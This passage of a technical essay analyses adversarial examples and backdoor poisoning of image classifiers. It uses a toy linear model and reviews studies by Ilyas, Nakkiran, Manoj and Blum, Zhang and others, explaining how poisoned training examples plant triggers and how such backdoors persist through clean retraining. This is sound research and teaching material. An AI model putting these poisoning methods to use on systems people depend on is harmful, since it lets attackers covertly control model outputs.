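which always has the correct sign. The weight of 20 looks extreme only because x₂ is so small. If x₂ had the same variance as x₁, the equivalent weight would be 2.

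Suppose an adversarial attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. The sign of x₁ can't change, since x₁ starts at +1 or −1. Moving x₂ by 0.2 against the label turns 0.1y into −0.1y, and the score becomes

$$y + 20 \cdot (-0.1y) = -y$$

The model is now wrong and the true label is unchanged.

Ilyas and colleagues' formulas lead to the same conclusion. Multiplying x₂ by 10 gives it variance 1, and x₁ and 10x₂ then both have usefulness 1 on clean data. After the worst permitted change, usefulness falls to 0.8 for x₁ and to −1 for 10x₂. Mutual information doesn't separate the two features in this way. On clean data x₂ fully determines the label, so a network that kept x₂ and discarded x₁ would still have a sufficient and minimal representation.

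A backdoor attacker uses x₃. Take a training set of 100 examples, half of them positive. The attacker picks ten negative examples, sets x₃ = 1 in each and changes the recorded label to +1. The weights (1, 20, 0) give these ten a score of −3, which disagrees with their recorded labels. Raising the third weight to 4 gives

$$-1 + 20 \cdot (-0.1) + 4 \cdot 1 = -3 + 4 = +1$$

and the model now fits all 100 recorded labels. Its scores on clean data are still 3y, because x₃ is 0 there. Once the model is in use, anyone can turn a negative input into a positive answer by setting x₃ to 1.

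In the poisoned set, all ten examples with x₃ = 1 have the recorded label +1, compared with 50 of the other 90. The true label of all ten is negative, so within this set the trigger predicts a positive recorded label but a negative true label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker would set x₃ = 1 only on positive examples, and the trigger would then predict both the recorded and the true label within that training set.

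A third model, with weights (1, 0, 0), uses only the number that defines the task:

| Weights | Score on clean data | Score after x₂ moves by 0.2 against the label | Score on a negative input with x₃ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | y | y | −1 |
| (1, 20, 0) | 3y | −y | −3 |
| (1, 20, 4) | 3y | −y | +1 |

All three models are 100% accurate on clean data, so a developer can't use accuracy to choose between them. The scores don't help either, because a model with weights (3, 0, 0) would also score exactly 3y on every clean example while ignoring x₂ and x₃. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) makes a similar point with a linear model whose inputs vary randomly around values set by the label. A learner that sees only ordinary data can't distinguish the robust features from the spurious ones, because both are related to the label in much the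 same way.

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes both attacks as adding a feature that "convinces" the model to give a certain output. In the example, x₂ could do this before anyone changed the training data, while x₃ could do it only after the attacker had changed ten training points.

### The objection that irrelevance is a human preference

The feature x₃ is clearly irrelevant because it predicts nothing on clean data. But x₂ predicts the label perfectly on the same data, so one could object that calling it irrelevant only expresses a human preference for x₁. Ilyas and colleagues come close to this position when they conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people chose the notion of similarity that makes the features count as non-robust.

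Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, takes the objection further. Many birds have more types of colour receptor than people do, so plumage that looks dull to a person may be vivid to a bird. Some non-robust features could be like these extra colours, which are real features of the plumage even though people can't see them. Others could be like lens flare in a photograph, which indicates where the light was but is a product of the camera. Buckner calls features of this second sort artifacts, and argues that whether something counts as an artifact can depend on the purpose of the investigation.

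The usual reply is that people specified the task. A training set alone can't specify it because, as Bell and Wang note, infinitely many functions fit the set perfectly. In the three-number example, the clean data fit a task defined by the sign of x₁ and one defined by the sign of x₂ equally well. x₂ is irrelevant because people decided that the sign of x₁ is the true label. If they had chosen the sign of x₂ instead, moving x₂ across zero would change the correct answer, and the "attack" would produce an input of the other class.

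The choice of task can be fairly arbitrary. Bell and Wang describe an ImageNet photograph of a person proudly holding up a fish. The label is "tench", the name of the fish, and ImageNet's most common list of categories has no label for an angler. Only the fish is relevant to this task, though the photographer might have said that the picture was about the angler. The reply is therefore that relevance depends on human choices but is not a matter of taste once the task is fixed.

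The reply is weaker for features that are called irrelevant only because people don't use them. If the task is to predict how a protein folds, the correct answer is a fact about the protein, and a pattern that no biologist can interpret might determine it.

Tasks of this kind also complicate the test of changing a feature and checking whether the label stays the same. Pneumonia affects how an X-ray looks, but editing the X-ray doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. If the true label is the patient's actual condition, every edit preserves it, even one that replaces the whole image. The test separates relevant from irrelevant features only if the label is a judgment of the edited image, such as one made by a panel of radiologists.

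A developer may have reason to use a feature even when it is clearly irrelevant to the true label. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary networks and adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features, on five collections of medical images. On PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, the ordinary network reached 88.6% accuracy (averaged over the classes) and the adversarially trained one 76.1%. When the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise and similar effects, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks did better on degraded images in four of the five collections. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two kinds of network should depend on where the model will be used.

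A developer faces no such choice with an artificial trigger. The trigger predicts nothing on clean data, so a model that ignores it loses no accuracy there.

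## Which features adversarial perturbations change

The attack on the three-number model worked because x₂ predicted the label in clean data. Adversarial perturbations of photographs, however, look like noise. Many researchers attributed them to quirks of the trained model, such as overfitting, in which a model fits accidents of its training examples that don't recur in new ones. On that view, the pattern that makes a network classify a horse as a ship has nothing to do with ships. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by altering the CIFAR-10 training images in two ways and training new networks on each version.

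### Keeping only what a robust network uses

They started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common type of image network. Just before such a network chooses a class, it reduces an image x to a list of numbers g(x), its representation. For every training image x, Ilyas and colleagues picked another training image at random. They then altered this second image by gradient descent until its representation was as close as possible to that of x:

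$$\min_{x_r} \|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The finished image $x_r$ received the label of x. The starting image was random, so anything left over from it is unrelated to that label. If x shows a frog and the starting image showed a ship, traces of the ship may remain, but across the set such traces occur equally often with every label. Only the features that the robust network uses should therefore still predict the label.

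Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on these "robustified" images, without adversarial training, and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they used the same method to build a second set of images from the representation of a normally trained network.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Under attack, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
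| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each colour value by only about 2 on the usual 0–255 scale.

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so ordinary training doesn't make a network this fragile on every dataset. Training on the robustified images still gave much less protection than adversarial training did, and later work has looked into why.

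### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The other experiment tests more directly what a perturbation contains. It has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves every class to the next one in the list, so that every cat gets the target "deer" and every deer the target "dog".
3. Perturb each image, within an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, until the network assigns it to its target class.
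4. Record the target as the image's label.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and test it on ordinary test images with their correct labels.

In the fixed-rule version, every image that looks like a cat to a person is labelled "deer". A network that learned the features people see would call real cats deer and get almost every test image wrong. But the new network classified 43.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was 63.3% with random targets and 95.3% with the original training set. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 64.4% with the fixed rule, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with the original training set.

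The training set in the fixed-rule version contained no correctly labelled cats, so the new network can only have learned to recognise cats from the perturbations that pushed images of other animals towards "cat". Those perturbations must therefore contain something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of cats.

The 43.7% is the strongest evidence even though it is the lowest figure, and the three-number model shows why. Leave out x₃, so that a clean example is (y, 0.1y), and let the attacker move both numbers by 0.2 towards a target t. With random targets, the robust number becomes

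$$x_1 = y + 0.2t$$

Since y and t are unrelated, the average of t · x₁ is 0.2. The attack has leaked a little of the robust feature into the new training set, and a learner that picked up this weak correlation would classify clean examples correctly by x₁. Success on clean data would then reveal nothing about x₂. With a fixed rule and two classes, t is always −y, and the numbers become

$$x_1 = -t + 0.2t = -0.8t, \qquad x_2 = -0.1t + 0.2t = 0.1t$$

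Now x₁ consistently indicates the wrong label. A learner that relies on x₁ will get every clean example wrong, and only x₂ can produce correct answers. Similarly, the network that scored 43.7% must have learned from the features that the perturbations changed, even though the visible content of the images also predicted the recorded labels.

Ilyas and colleagues also found that this network followed the visible content for 16.2% of the test images, answering "deer" for a cat, for example. When they used an adversarially trained network to compute the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% of the answers correct and 65.5% following the shifted labels. Small perturbations can't change the features such a network uses very much, so the new network had little to learn from except the visible content.

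### Why one perturbation fools several networks

Adversarial examples made for one network often transfer, meaning they also fool networks that were trained separately or built differently. The magic words in the spam experiment also transferred from a simple filter to BERT and GPT-2.

Useful non-robust features would explain this. Two networks trained on pictures of the same ten classes will probably learn many of the same features, and a perturbation that reverses one of these will mislead both networks. To check, Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the types that had learned more from these images. Five types is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect if the networks shared features.

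### Objections and replies in *Distill*

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published comments on these experiments, and the original team replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019).

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured how much robust features had leaked into the relabelled images. He used ten very simple features from a robust linear classifier, since one can calculate exactly how far a perturbation could shift them. A classifier trained on the random-target images using only these features got 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images right. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features may also have leaked. (Goh compares it with a total of 88%, which seems to be the ImageNet result. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%.) With fixed targets, the same method gave 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so Goh found no leakage there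 and considered that result the sounder of the two. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version partly because of this concern.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing a new network can use. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into an airplane may make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and blue is then a real feature of the target class. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks f₁ to f₁₀ on the same data as the target network f and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

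$$L(f, x', t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x', y)\right]$$

The left-hand term favors perturbations that make f predict the target t. The other term favors perturbations that keep the ten other networks predicting the original label y, which rules out any feature they share with f.

Under a limit of 8/255 per pixel, these perturbations still fooled f 98.6% of the time, but they made a newly trained network give the target answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with the new perturbations, the resulting network learned only the visible animals, so it classified just 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label for 75.9%.

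Nakkiran also constructed a task that has no non-robust features by any reasonable standard. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and one in ten has the wrong label. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear classifier solves the task and withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was also robust after one pass through the 10,000 training images. But once Nakkiran had trained it to fit 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel reversed its prediction on almost every test image. Since the images had no non-robust features, the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels.

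Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing a model's bugs therefore won't be enough to make it robust. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support the proposed link between features and transfer, because the perturbations don't transfer and a new network learns nothing from them.

The relabelling result also varies considerably with the set-up. In Nakkiran's fixed-rule experiment, with ordinary perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel, the network got 23.7% of test images right and gave the shifted label for 40.4%, so it followed the visible content more often than the changed features. Ilyas and colleagues found the reverse, with 43.7% correct. Two later replications on CIFAR-10 reached 33.4% and 21.9%. All four accuracies are well above the 10% expected from guessing, and further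 above the near-zero accuracy that the visible content alone would produce, but 43.7% is at the high end.

Nakkiran's comment ends by considering an attacker who perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place. The network then trains on images labelled "cat" that contain the non-robust features of deer, and will tend to classify real deer as cats. Nakkiran infers from Ilyas and colleagues' result, by the symmetry of the labels, that an attacker could make a network give such shifted answers 43.7% of the time. This is data poisoning with almost invisible changes to the images. Unlike a backdoor, it needs no trigger when the model is in use, because ordinary pictures of deer already contain the features that mislead the model.

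Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that the perturbations might not be needed. He trained a network on unmodified images that were all mislabelled, and it still did better than chance on the original test set. On this reading, the relabelling experiment is one case of learning from another model's mistakes. Engstrom and colleagues replied with the example of a fairly accurate network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and therefore calls a horse in a meadow a frog. A new network trained on that mistake also learns to associate green with frogs, which helps it with real frogs. The new network does learn from the old one's errors, but those errors are useful only because the features behind them predict labels in real photographs. Wallace's result makes the relabelling experiment less surprising, but it doesn't provide a rival explanation of the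 perturbations.

### Usefulness under other kinds of training

Backdoor triggers are useful for classification even though they capture nothing about the object. This was one reason for the tests in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, which found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels.

The researchers made robustified images and control images by Ilyas and colleagues' method, then trained networks on them in four ways: ordinary training with labels, matching differently altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They then fitted a simple linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust features and 0.307 for the non-robust ones. For Tiny-ImageNet,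 a reduced version of ImageNet, the lowest ratios were 0.672 and 0.134.

Adversarial examples transferred easily between different types of network trained on labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when these were of the same type. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training and compares them to backdoor patterns.

Non-robust features, like backdoor triggers, are of little use outside the task for which a network learned them. Unlike triggers, though, they help a network label unmodified test photographs correctly. A network trained to fill in missing patches may have little use for a faint pattern that separates cats from dogs. The limited use of non-robust features across tasks weakens the idea that any network trained on these photographs would learn the same ones, since which ones it learns depends partly on its training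 task.

### Fragile parts of visible features

A non-robust feature might be an artifact unrelated to the animal in the picture, or it might be a small piece of something people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, that looks meaningless in isolation. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) describe the second kind as entangled with robust features and devise a test for it.

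In one experiment, a network was trained on fixed-rule images, so that anything it learned from robust features would lower its accuracy on correctly labelled images. It was then tested on robustified images, in which only the features of a robust network should be useful. If non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones, the network should have scored below chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on how robust the network used to make the test images was. On nine classes of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. The CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance, but the ImageNet result is hard to explain unless robust and non-robust features are somewhat entangled.

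Springer and colleagues also computed perturbations on networks with different amounts of adversarial training and tested them on ordinary networks. Perturbations from a very slightly robust network, trained against changes of about 1/16 in the ℓ2-norm, unexpectedly transferred better than those from an ordinary one, and much better when the aim was a particular wrong answer. Shared features account for transfer, and separately trained networks seem to have more in common in their slightly robust features than in their most fragile ones. An ordinary network classified 58.3% of test images correctly when the images contained only another ordinary network's features, and 79.9% when they contained only those of a slightly robust network.

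### Separating features from bugs

Nakkiran had to construct his adversarial bugs deliberately. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) examines how many ordinary adversarial examples are also bugs. It defines a bug as an adversarial example that works without adding or removing any feature that is predictive in the data, and it uses other networks to identify such examples.

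For each network under attack, they trained four more of the same type on the same data, differing only in their random starting parameters. They averaged the class probabilities that these four gave, first for the original image x and then for the adversarial example x\*. The Jensen–Shannon distance, written JS, measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. Their score is

$$\frac{JS\left(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x^*)\right)}{\text{average } JS \text{ between clean images of the two classes}}$$

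where $\tilde f$ is the average of the four networks. A score near 1 means that the other networks see as large a difference between x and x\* as between, say, a real cat and a real deer. A score near 0 means that they hardly notice the change, so the perturbation exploits a peculiarity of one network.

The score is based on the assumption that a perturbation which affects the other networks must be changing features of the data. Crawford and colleagues checked this without using other networks. During training, they had randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured the images, a common way to teach a network features that survive such changes. If an adversarial example contains real features, it should survive them too. After these random changes, 95.1% of the examples from an ordinary attack kept their target label, compared with only 3.9% of those made by Nakkiran's method.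 Of the latter, 85.7% went back to the label of the original image, so small changes to the image usually remove these bugs.

The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10 and so were probably bugs.

| Largest change per pixel | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
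| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Small perturbations are often bugs because they can't change an image enough to alter a feature. Larger ones mostly change features. Crawford and colleagues argue that this happens because predictive features influence the loss most, so an attack that follows the gradient tends to find them. The adversarially trained network has larger shares of bugs but far fewer successful attacks. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it classified 61.6% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary network.

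The two weaknesses also respond to different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, reduced the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the average perturbation needed to change the network's features stayed at 0.013 per pixel (with pixel values from 0 to 1), while adversarial training raised it to 0.051. The drop in bugs without any change in how fragile the features were is good evidence that the weaknesses are separate. Crawford and colleagues still expect a continuous range between them, with many examples that exploit both.

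Their measure also helps to explain why training on robustified images protects a network so incompletely. A network trained this way kept only 2.0% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. Only 9.6% of the successful attacks had low scores, whereas most would have if bugs were responsible for the difference. The network had gone back to using non-robust features. When Crawford and colleagues used its representation to make a second generation of robustified images, these looked more like the control images than like the first generation. Entanglement would explain this. An image that contains a robust feature also contains the fragile parts of that feature, and ordinary training can use those parts on their own, so the training set doesn't determine which features a network learns.

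### When a network stores too many features in too few numbers

*Superposition* starts from how a network stores features, while the explanations so far start from patterns in images. A layer that computes 512 numbers can represent many more than 512 features if each feature is a direction, meaning a particular combination of those numbers. At most 512 directions can all be at right angles to one another, so some of the features must overlap, and activating one slightly activates others. Researchers call this interference. It stays small in ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can choose a combination of small changes whose interference adds up.

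A small example shows how this can preserve the true label. Let an input consist of three numbers, which measure the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3, and let the true class be the one with the largest number. The network has to squeeze them into two numbers, so it gives the classes the directions

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The network multiplies each direction by its evidence and adds the results to get a point h. Its score for a class is the dot product of h with that class's direction. For the input (0.8, 1, 0), h is (0.8, 1), the scores are 0.8, 1 and 0.04, and the network correctly predicts class 2. Suppose an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 from 0 to 0.2 and leaves the evidence for classes 1 and 2 unchanged. Then h becomes (0.96, 0.88), the scores become 0.96, 0.88 and 0.24, and the network predicts class 1, although the true class is still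 2. If h had three numbers instead of two, the network could have kept the three directions at right angles, and the change would not have affected the first two scores.

Stevinson and colleagues studied larger networks of this kind on their artificial task, in which each class has a group of numbers as its evidence. If $W_e$ is the matrix that compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions of the current and the desired class, the most efficient attack of a given ℓ2 size satisfies

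$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

In the small example, the best direction for moving an input from class 2 to class 1 is (1, −1, 1.4), so the largest change is to class 3, which is neither the source nor the target. Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with the perturbations produced by projected gradient descent, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.97 for networks that compress 6 classes into 2 numbers, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 numbers and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of 0.

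Close agreement is expected here, because these networks are linear and both the formula and the attack follow the slope of the scores. The results without compression are more telling. With as many internal dimensions as classes, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at different perturbation sizes produced no successful attack that left the true class unchanged. With the number of internal dimensions fixed, robustness fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

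Superposition offers another explanation for transfer. If two networks arrange their features at the same angles, the same perturbation causes the same interference in both. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the evidence for different classes occurred together in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points settled on different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the classes came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. The data therefore still matter, because they determine the arrangement. In the strongly correlated data, evidence for one class also helps to predict its neighbours, so the experiment doesn't fully separate shared encoding from shared predictive features.

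The same pattern appeared in vision transformers, which are more complex image networks, when Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final classification. An attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the angles between the class directions. When the layer compressed CIFAR-10's ten classes into two numbers, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten numbers it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stronger weight decay (a standard technique that keeps parameters small) had a similar effect in a transformer without the added layer. It reduced the number of dimensions the transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability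 but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 numbers and reconstruct them. When they increased superposition by making each feature rarer, vulnerability rose with it, apart from one dip. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

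Gorton and Lewis had only indirect evidence that superposition makes a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet vulnerable. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations with a small number of active features and should do worse when more features overlap. The autoencoders did better on adversarially trained networks. Images perturbed with projected gradient descent also activated about 2.8 times as many features in the ordinary network's last block of layers as clean images did, which fits an attack that works through many small interferences. But Gorton and Lewis could not directly change superposition in a network of this size, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability or estimate how much it contributes.

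### How much comes from the data

A network's vulnerability to adversarial perturbations changes when researchers alter the training images but keep the training method, as with the robustified set. It also changes when they keep the data but alter the network, for example by widening its narrowest layer. So neither the data nor the network's encoding can be the whole cause.

The fixed-rule experiment is the hardest result to explain by encoding alone. If a perturbation only exploited interference inside one network, a new network trained on the perturbed images should learn nothing about real cats, as happened with Nakkiran's bugs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations combine many interfering features, each of them useful, so a new network can learn from the mixture. They don't test this, and it assumes that the data contain useful features. Their suggestion is better seen as an account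 of how a perturbation activates those features than as an alternative explanation.

How a network encodes a feature better explains why that feature can be fragile in one network and not in another. Under Ilyas and colleagues' definition, whether a feature is robust depends on the data and the perturbation set. Stevinson and colleagues argue that it also depends on the direction the network uses to represent the feature. An attacker can use the feature to make the network confuse two classes unless that direction is at right angles to the directions that decide between them.

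Crawford and colleagues' figures suggest that, for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks change features that other networks also use. This is probably the best available estimate of the share of attacks that the data account explains, though it may be somewhat too high. The score counts any perturbation that affects the other four networks as a change to features of the data, but networks of the same type trained on the same images may also share accidents of encoding.

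Bugs are more common at smaller perturbation limits, and they complicate the contrast between adversarial perturbations and triggers. A bug, unlike a non-robust feature, does not predict the label in clean data, so it resembles an artificial trigger before poisoning. The attacker does not have to plant a bug, but has to search for it in a particular network and can't expect it to work on another.

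## Which features backdoor triggers add

Training on poisoned examples turns a trigger that predicts nothing in clean data into a feature that the network uses.

### How training makes a pattern predictive

The three-number model shows how this happens. Its training set had 90 clean examples and ten poisoned ones, which were negative examples with x₃ set to 1 and the recorded label changed to +1. Suppose the weights are still (1, 20, 0), so the model ignores x₃, and training uses the logistic loss, a standard choice:

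$$L = \log\left(1 + e^{-ys}\right)$$

Here s is the model's score and y the recorded label. Gradient descent then moves each weight $w_j$ in proportion to the sum, over all examples, of

$$\frac{y \, x_j}{1 + e^{ys}}$$

An example affects this sum a lot if the model gets it badly wrong and very little if the model gets it confidently right. For w₃, the clean examples contribute nothing because x₃ is 0 in every one of them. The ten poisoned examples contribute +0.95 each, for a total of +9.5.

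The poisoned examples also pull w₁ down by 9.5, because they have a negative x₁ and a positive recorded label. The clean examples push it up by only 4.3, so at this point training would make the model rely less on x₁, the number that defines the task. But if w₃ rises to 4, the poisoned examples get a score of +1 and their pull on w₁ shrinks to 2.7, which is less than the clean examples' push. Learning the trigger removes most of the conflict between the two groups, which is why the model can stay accurate on clean data.

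This depends on x₃ being rare in clean data. If some clean negative examples also had x₃ = 1, the training set would contain identical inputs with opposite recorded labels, and no model could fit them all.

### Directions that clean data leave unused

Manoj and Blum prove a general version of this result in their Theorem 3. Their classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum of features, some of which are always zero on clean data. The trigger changes only these features, making at least one of them nonzero, always with the same sign. Under these conditions, a learner that fits the whole training set will, with high probability, learn a classifier that is accurate on clean data and gives the target label to nearly all triggered inputs of the other class.

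The proof first constructs a classifier that fits both the clean and the poisoned examples. Let v\*(x) be the score behind the true label, R the largest size of that score on the clean training data, t the target label (+1 or −1), and v_j an unused feature that the trigger makes positive. If m is the smallest value of v_j among the poisoned examples, the classifier is

$$\hat h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\left(v^*(x) + t \cdot \frac{2R}{m} \cdot v_j(x)\right)$$

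On clean inputs v_j is zero, so the answer is always correct. On the poisoned examples the added term is at least 2R, which outweighs the original score. In the three-number model, v\*(x) is x₁ and both R and m are 1, so the weights are (1, 0, 2). A negative input with the trigger scores −1 + 2 = +1. This model gives x₂ zero weight, so a model can have a backdoor without using any non-robust feature.

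The learner may choose a different classifier that also fits the data. The rest of the proof therefore uses a standard result from learning theory, uniform convergence, which covers every classifier in the class at once. It shows that a number of poisoned examples proportional to

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

is enough. Here ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack may fail, and δ is the permitted probability that the whole attack fails. VC(H), the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of classifiers is: it is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. The attacker needs enough poisoned examples, but they can make up a vanishingly small share of the training set.

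Theorem 3 seems to require an attacker who knows which features are unused. Theorem 5 removes this requirement for linear classifiers with many unused dimensions. Suppose inputs consist of d numbers but clean data vary in only s independent directions. If the attacker picks a trigger of length 1 in a random direction, its component within those s directions has length about √(s/d). With s = 100 and d = 1,000,000, that is 0.01. Nearly all of the trigger lies in directions in which clean data don't vary, and the small remainder can't change a true label as long as every example is further than this length from the boundary between the classes.

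MNIST comes close to the setting of Theorem 3 because the corners of its images are blank. Photographs fit less exactly because their corner pixels vary, although a particular pattern of black and white squares will hardly ever occur there by chance.

### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum also study when a backdoor is possible. They use memorization capacity, which measures how much a class of classifiers can learn on top of the real task.

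The memorization capacity of a class of classifiers is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs that the class can memorize. The class can memorize a group of sets if, for every way of assigning one label to each set, it contains a classifier that gives all inputs in each set the assigned label and still agrees with the true labeler on clean data with probability 1. The capacity can't exceed the class's VC dimension.

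Each permitted backdoor trigger defines a set containing all the inputs outside the target class with that trigger added. If the hypothesis class can memorize at least one of these sets, it contains a classifier that is right on clean data and gives the target label to everything in the set, so an attack with that trigger succeeds once there are enough poisoned examples. Otherwise, no such classifier exists and every attack fails. Nonzero capacity is therefore necessary and sufficient for a backdoor attack to succeed in this framework. With a capacity of k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

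For linear classifiers whose clean data span s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. In the three-number model, all clean examples lie on a single line, so the capacity is at least 2. One unused direction is x₃. Moving along the other breaks the clean-data pattern that x₂ is always a tenth of x₁. So a trigger can be either a new mark or an unusual combination of ordinary features.

Manoj and Blum also describe a setting in which no attack succeeds. The classifiers are linear, with a boundary through the origin, and the possible inputs form a convex region, such as a solid ball, excluding the true boundary itself. Every ball inside the region, however small, has a nonzero probability of containing a clean example. A classifier whose boundary is tilted away from the true one mislabels a wedge of the region, and clean data will sometimes fall in that wedge. A classifier that makes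 no mistakes on clean data is therefore right everywhere in the region, including on triggered inputs.

Full coverage alone doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the hypothesis class may be more flexible than the task requires. Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label changes s times across that range. A classifier that may change its answer up to d times can use two spare changes to flip its answer at a single point and flip it back. A random clean input has zero probability of landing on that point. Each flipped point takes two changes, so the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down.

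Neural networks are very flexible, and photographs cover very little of the space of possible images, so one would expect both to leave room for a backdoor. This is an analogy, however, because uniform convergence and the VC dimension don't explain how neural networks generalise, as Manoj and Blum note.

### How separate the backdoor is in a real network

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, tested how far something similar happens in an image network. They compared the gradient on clean images with the gradient on triggered ones, that is, the directions in which each group of images would change the network's parameters. If θ_b are the parameters once the network has learned the backdoor, and further training on clean data moves them to θ_c, the output for a triggered image x becomes approximately

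$$f(x, \theta_c) \approx f(x, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

When the two directions in the last term are orthogonal, the term is zero and clean training does not change the backdoor. The three-number model is an extreme case because clean examples never change w₃.

They also measured how linearly the neurons most involved in the backdoor respond to their inputs. They added noise to those inputs and checked how well a linear formula predicted the change in the neurons' outputs. A score of 1 means a perfect fit. The table shows some of their results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

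| Trigger | Attack success after 10 passes through the data | Angle after 100 passes | Linearity after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (BadNets) | 100% | 79° | 0.99 |
| Pattern blended into the image | 100% | 73° | 1.00 |
| Slight warping of the image | 95% | 65° | 0.82 |
| Photo filter | 93% | 62° | 0.82 |
| Artificial reflection | 96% | 61° | 0.88 |
| Combination of ordinary features | 93% | 43° | 0.68 |
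| No backdoor | – | 42° | 0.47 |

The network learned the backdoor long before the main task. After ten passes through the training data, the patch worked every time, while accuracy on clean images was 71% and later rose to 94%. In another test, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on poisoned data for ten passes and then on clean data alone for 100. The patch still worked every time.

Counting an angle of about 70° as orthogonal is generous. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions would be almost exactly 90° apart, so even the patch's gradient is partly aligned with the clean one. The differences between triggers are more informative than the absolute angles. A patch adds a feature that is of little use for the main task, while a combination of ordinary features makes the network reuse what it has learned about real objects.

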